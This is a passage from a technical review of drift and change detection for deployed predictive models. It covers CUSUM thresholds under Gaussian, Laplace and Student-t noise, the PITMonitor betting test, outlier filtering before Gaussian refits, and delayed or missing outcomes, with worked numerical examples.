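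*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) restates the classical result that, if the densities are correct, a threshold of $h=\log\gamma$ gives an average of at least $\gamma$ readings before a false alarm. The average delay after a shift is roughly $h$ divided by the average $\ell_t$ under the drift. For one false alarm per million readings, or every 100 days, $h$ is 13.8. A drift of half a standard deviation adds 0.125 per reading on average, so detection takes about 110 readings, or 16 minutes. With the same false-alarm rate, an alarm triggered by a single large error in the direction of the drift would need a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations and would take about 95,000 readings, more than nine days, to detect the drift.

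The next table shows how much one reading adds to the sum when $\delta=0.5$.

| Reading too long by | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, $\nu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 20 cm | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 1 m | 4.88 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Three one-metre faults in quick succession push the Gaussian sum past 13.8. The Laplace sum needs at least 20 readings to reach that level and the Student-t sum at least 17, however large the errors are. When the noise is Gaussian, the Student-t sum takes only about 11% longer than the Gaussian sum to detect a small drift at the same false-alarm rate.

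*Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection* (2009) finds that heavy-tailed inputs cause many more false alarms when a detector sums raw values, and that the correct log-likelihood ratio turns many heavy-tailed inputs into light-tailed ones.

Heavy tails do not always change the false-alarm rate much. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) designed a chart for Gaussian data and simulated it with Student-t data. Even at $\nu=5$, the average run length before a false alarm stayed within 0.2 of its target of 30 samples. Mixing in 10% contaminated data reduced the average to about 26. But each sample combined five measurements, and extreme values have few chances to occur in a run of 30 samples. The tail matters much more for a robot that should raise only one false alarm per million readings.

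When the noise distribution is uncertain, the operator can set $h$ by resampling past errors, as in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009). *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) replaces the errors with signed ranks, so the false-alarm rate does not depend on the shape of the noise.

Outliers can also hide a shift by inflating the estimated scale. If 1% of past readings were off by ten standard deviations, the estimated variance doubles, and an alarm meant to go off at four standard deviations goes off only at 5.6 of the original ones. In simulations, *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) found that outliers made an ordinary CUSUM test miss real changes, and that truncating extreme values restored most of the test's power.

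### Checking every day

Repeated checks are another source of false alarms. A calibration test at the 5% level, run on new data every day for a year, gives about 18 false alarms on average even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The method, PITMonitor, works like a series of bets. It computes the probability integral transform (PIT) of each outcome and ranks that value against all earlier PIT values. If the PIT values are independent and their distribution stays the same, every rank is equally likely. PITMonitor starts with one unit of money, bets that some ranks are more likely than others, and raises an alarm when its total reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20.

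PITMonitor tests for a change in the PIT distribution, so a model with the wrong tail does not cause false alarms as long as its error stays the same. The tests in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) instead check whether the PIT values are uniform. Suppose a Gaussian model has the correct variance but the outcomes are Student-t with $\nu=5$. With the excess NLL of 0.047 per outcome calculated earlier, a bettor who knew the true distribution would reach the alarm threshold of 20 units after about 65 outcomes. The alarm would correctly indicate that the model is miscalibrated, but not that the distribution had shifted.

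Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams with a Gaussian network, and it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them. After an abrupt change, PITMonitor needed 77 outcomes on average to detect it, compared with 27 for ADWIN, an older detector that adapts the length of its window. When the change began in only part of the input space, PITMonitor needed 1,919 outcomes and ADWIN 115. ADWIN had fewer false alarms in this test (0.9%), but it doesn't guarantee a limit on them over an unlimited stream. The network was well calibrated before the change, so the experiment does not show how either method performs when the model's tail assumption is wrong.

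### Telling a fault from a lasting shift

A single extreme reading could be a fault or the first sign of a shift. Only later readings can show which it is, so any monitor that ignores isolated faults will detect shifts with some delay.

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) studied this trade-off in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, using measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole. The readings jump when the probe enters a new type of rock, but they also drop for short periods when it malfunctions. Their method divides the series into the segments that minimise the total loss plus a penalty for each changepoint. They prove that with any unbounded loss, the method puts a single sufficiently extreme reading in its own segment.

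The negative log-likelihoods of all three families are unbounded, so a single reading can be mistaken for a shift if it is extreme enough. With the penalty that Fearnhead and Rigaill used on the borehole data, the reading would need to be about 12 standard deviations from the centre under the Gaussian, 50 under the Laplace and 200,000 under the Student-t with $\nu=5$. In practice, the Student-t is therefore almost as resistant to isolated outliers as a bounded loss.

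Fearnhead and Rigaill recommend squared error with a cap. On the borehole data, the cap was four times the noise variance and the penalty for adding a change was 70 times the noise variance, so a segment had to be longer than $70/4=17.5$ readings to be detected. The method did not flag the malfunctions as changes. It found all the obvious changes, the last after 40 readings and the others after 21 to 27. A higher cap shortens the delay but gives malfunctions more influence.

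They also simulated Student-t noise with $\nu$ from 3 to 100. When $\nu$ was small, the capped loss gave the most accurate estimates of the mean in every scenario except one with very short segments, which it could treat as groups of outliers. It lost little accuracy when the noise was nearly Gaussian.

The spread of the errors can also help distinguish a malfunction from a lasting shift. Twenty consecutive depth errors scattered between 20 centimetres and 3 metres suggest a malfunction, while twenty all close to 30 centimetres suggest a lasting shift. A sum of truncated errors can look the same in both cases. The segment method distinguishes them because it must fit all the readings in a new segment with one mean.

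Requiring several series to be anomalous at the same time also helps reduce false alarms. Hyndman and Frazier analysed French death rates from 1816 to 1999 for 172 combinations of age and sex. They expected about 292 false alarms at a 1% threshold, so they kept an anomaly only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous in the same year. The remaining years matched wars and epidemics.

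### Removing outliers before a Gaussian refit

A Student-t model can also filter outliers from the data before a Gaussian model is fitted. Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, used this approach in Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of an experiment that takes a lot of time or money to run, using a model fitted to past trials to choose the next one. They fit a Gaussian process with a Student-t likelihood and mark results below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of its predictions as outliers. They then fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the remaining results.

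The method reclassifies all results each time it runs the filter, usually in every second trial after the first ten, so no result is permanently excluded. If the filter marks more than half the results as outliers, the method treats this as a filter failure and uses all of them.

On simulated functions with eight inputs and 10% or 20% outliers, the method did about as well as standard optimisation did without outliers. It also beat models that kept the Student-t throughout, probably in part because the Gaussian refit is faster and more stable with few data. The unfiltered Gaussian stopped improving.

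The same filter is riskier for monitoring. In a simulation of a walking robot, it also removed some real falls because they did not fit the model. This did not harm the search for a good gait, but a safety monitor must not discard falls. After a lasting shift, the first new readings are also outliers under a model trained on old ones, so the filter removes them and refitting reproduces the old model. With 10,000 old readings, the safeguard would not react until about 10,000 new ones had accumulated. It is safer to keep the removed readings and monitor how many there are and whether they agree with each other.

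Filtering also makes the refitted scale too small. If the noise is Gaussian and the filter removes the outer 5% on each side, the standard deviation of the remaining errors is only 79% of the true one. A 95% interval then covers 88% of outcomes, and an alarm at four standard deviations goes off 16 times a day instead of 0.6. Removing only the outer 0.5% on each side reduces the standard deviation by about 4%. In either case, the operator should reset the scale on held-out data with only confirmed faults removed.

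### Late and missing outcomes

Outcomes may arrive too late to be useful. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the delay with the time the drift takes to complete. An outcome delayed by a quarter of that time still arrives before the new conditions have replaced the old ones, but if the delay is twice that time, the conditions that produced the outcome are gone when it arrives.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors without access to outcomes gave no reliable signal. An alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, but it never went off during the simulation when outcomes arrived after realistic delays of months or years.

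Forecasts made several steps ahead also require a higher alarm threshold, because their errors overlap. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) raises the betting threshold from $1/\alpha$ to $e\log(k)/\alpha$ for forecasts $k>1$ steps ahead. At the 5% level and 12 steps ahead, the threshold rises from 20 to about 135.

Missing outcomes are a more serious problem if they aren't missing at random. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the measured error can be biased, rather than only out of date, if the delay or which outcomes arrive depends on the model or the outcome. For example, if the Kinect returns no reading from glass and the network is worst at glass, the remaining readings will make the network look more accurate than it is.

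If only a few reliable outcomes are available, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can use them more efficiently. The method fills in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions, computes the average loss, and uses the few true outcomes to correct the bias. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, but the loss must lie between 0 and 1. This rules out the plain NLL for all three families. The method could instead use a capped and rescaled NLL, or a loss that is 1 when an outcome falls outside its prediction interval and 0 otherwise.

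### Monitoring in practice

Recent studies of monitoring rarely isolate the effect of the tail assumption, and none seems to compare Gaussian and Student-t monitors in a deployed system. *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitor for supply-chain forecasts, raises an alarm when three of four detectors agree. It reports detecting 98% of drifts, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a median delay of five days. These figures are for the combined detectors, so they do not show whether a different likelihood would have helped.

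*Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) shows both kinds of surprise in its forecasts of unemployment from 2000 to 2025. The residuals had isolated outliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. From 2008, they rose gradually because the model kept underestimating unemployment, then returned towards zero as the model adapted. A monitor for single large errors is suited to isolated outliers, and a cumulative sum is suited to a gradual rise.

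A change in either the sensor or the world can trigger an alarm. To distinguish them, *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) predicts each sensor's reading from the vehicle's speed, torque and other sensors. After an alarm, it tests which sensor's replacement most reduces the disagreement. A robot with only one depth sensor has no such check, so its operator would have to measure a few distances by hand.
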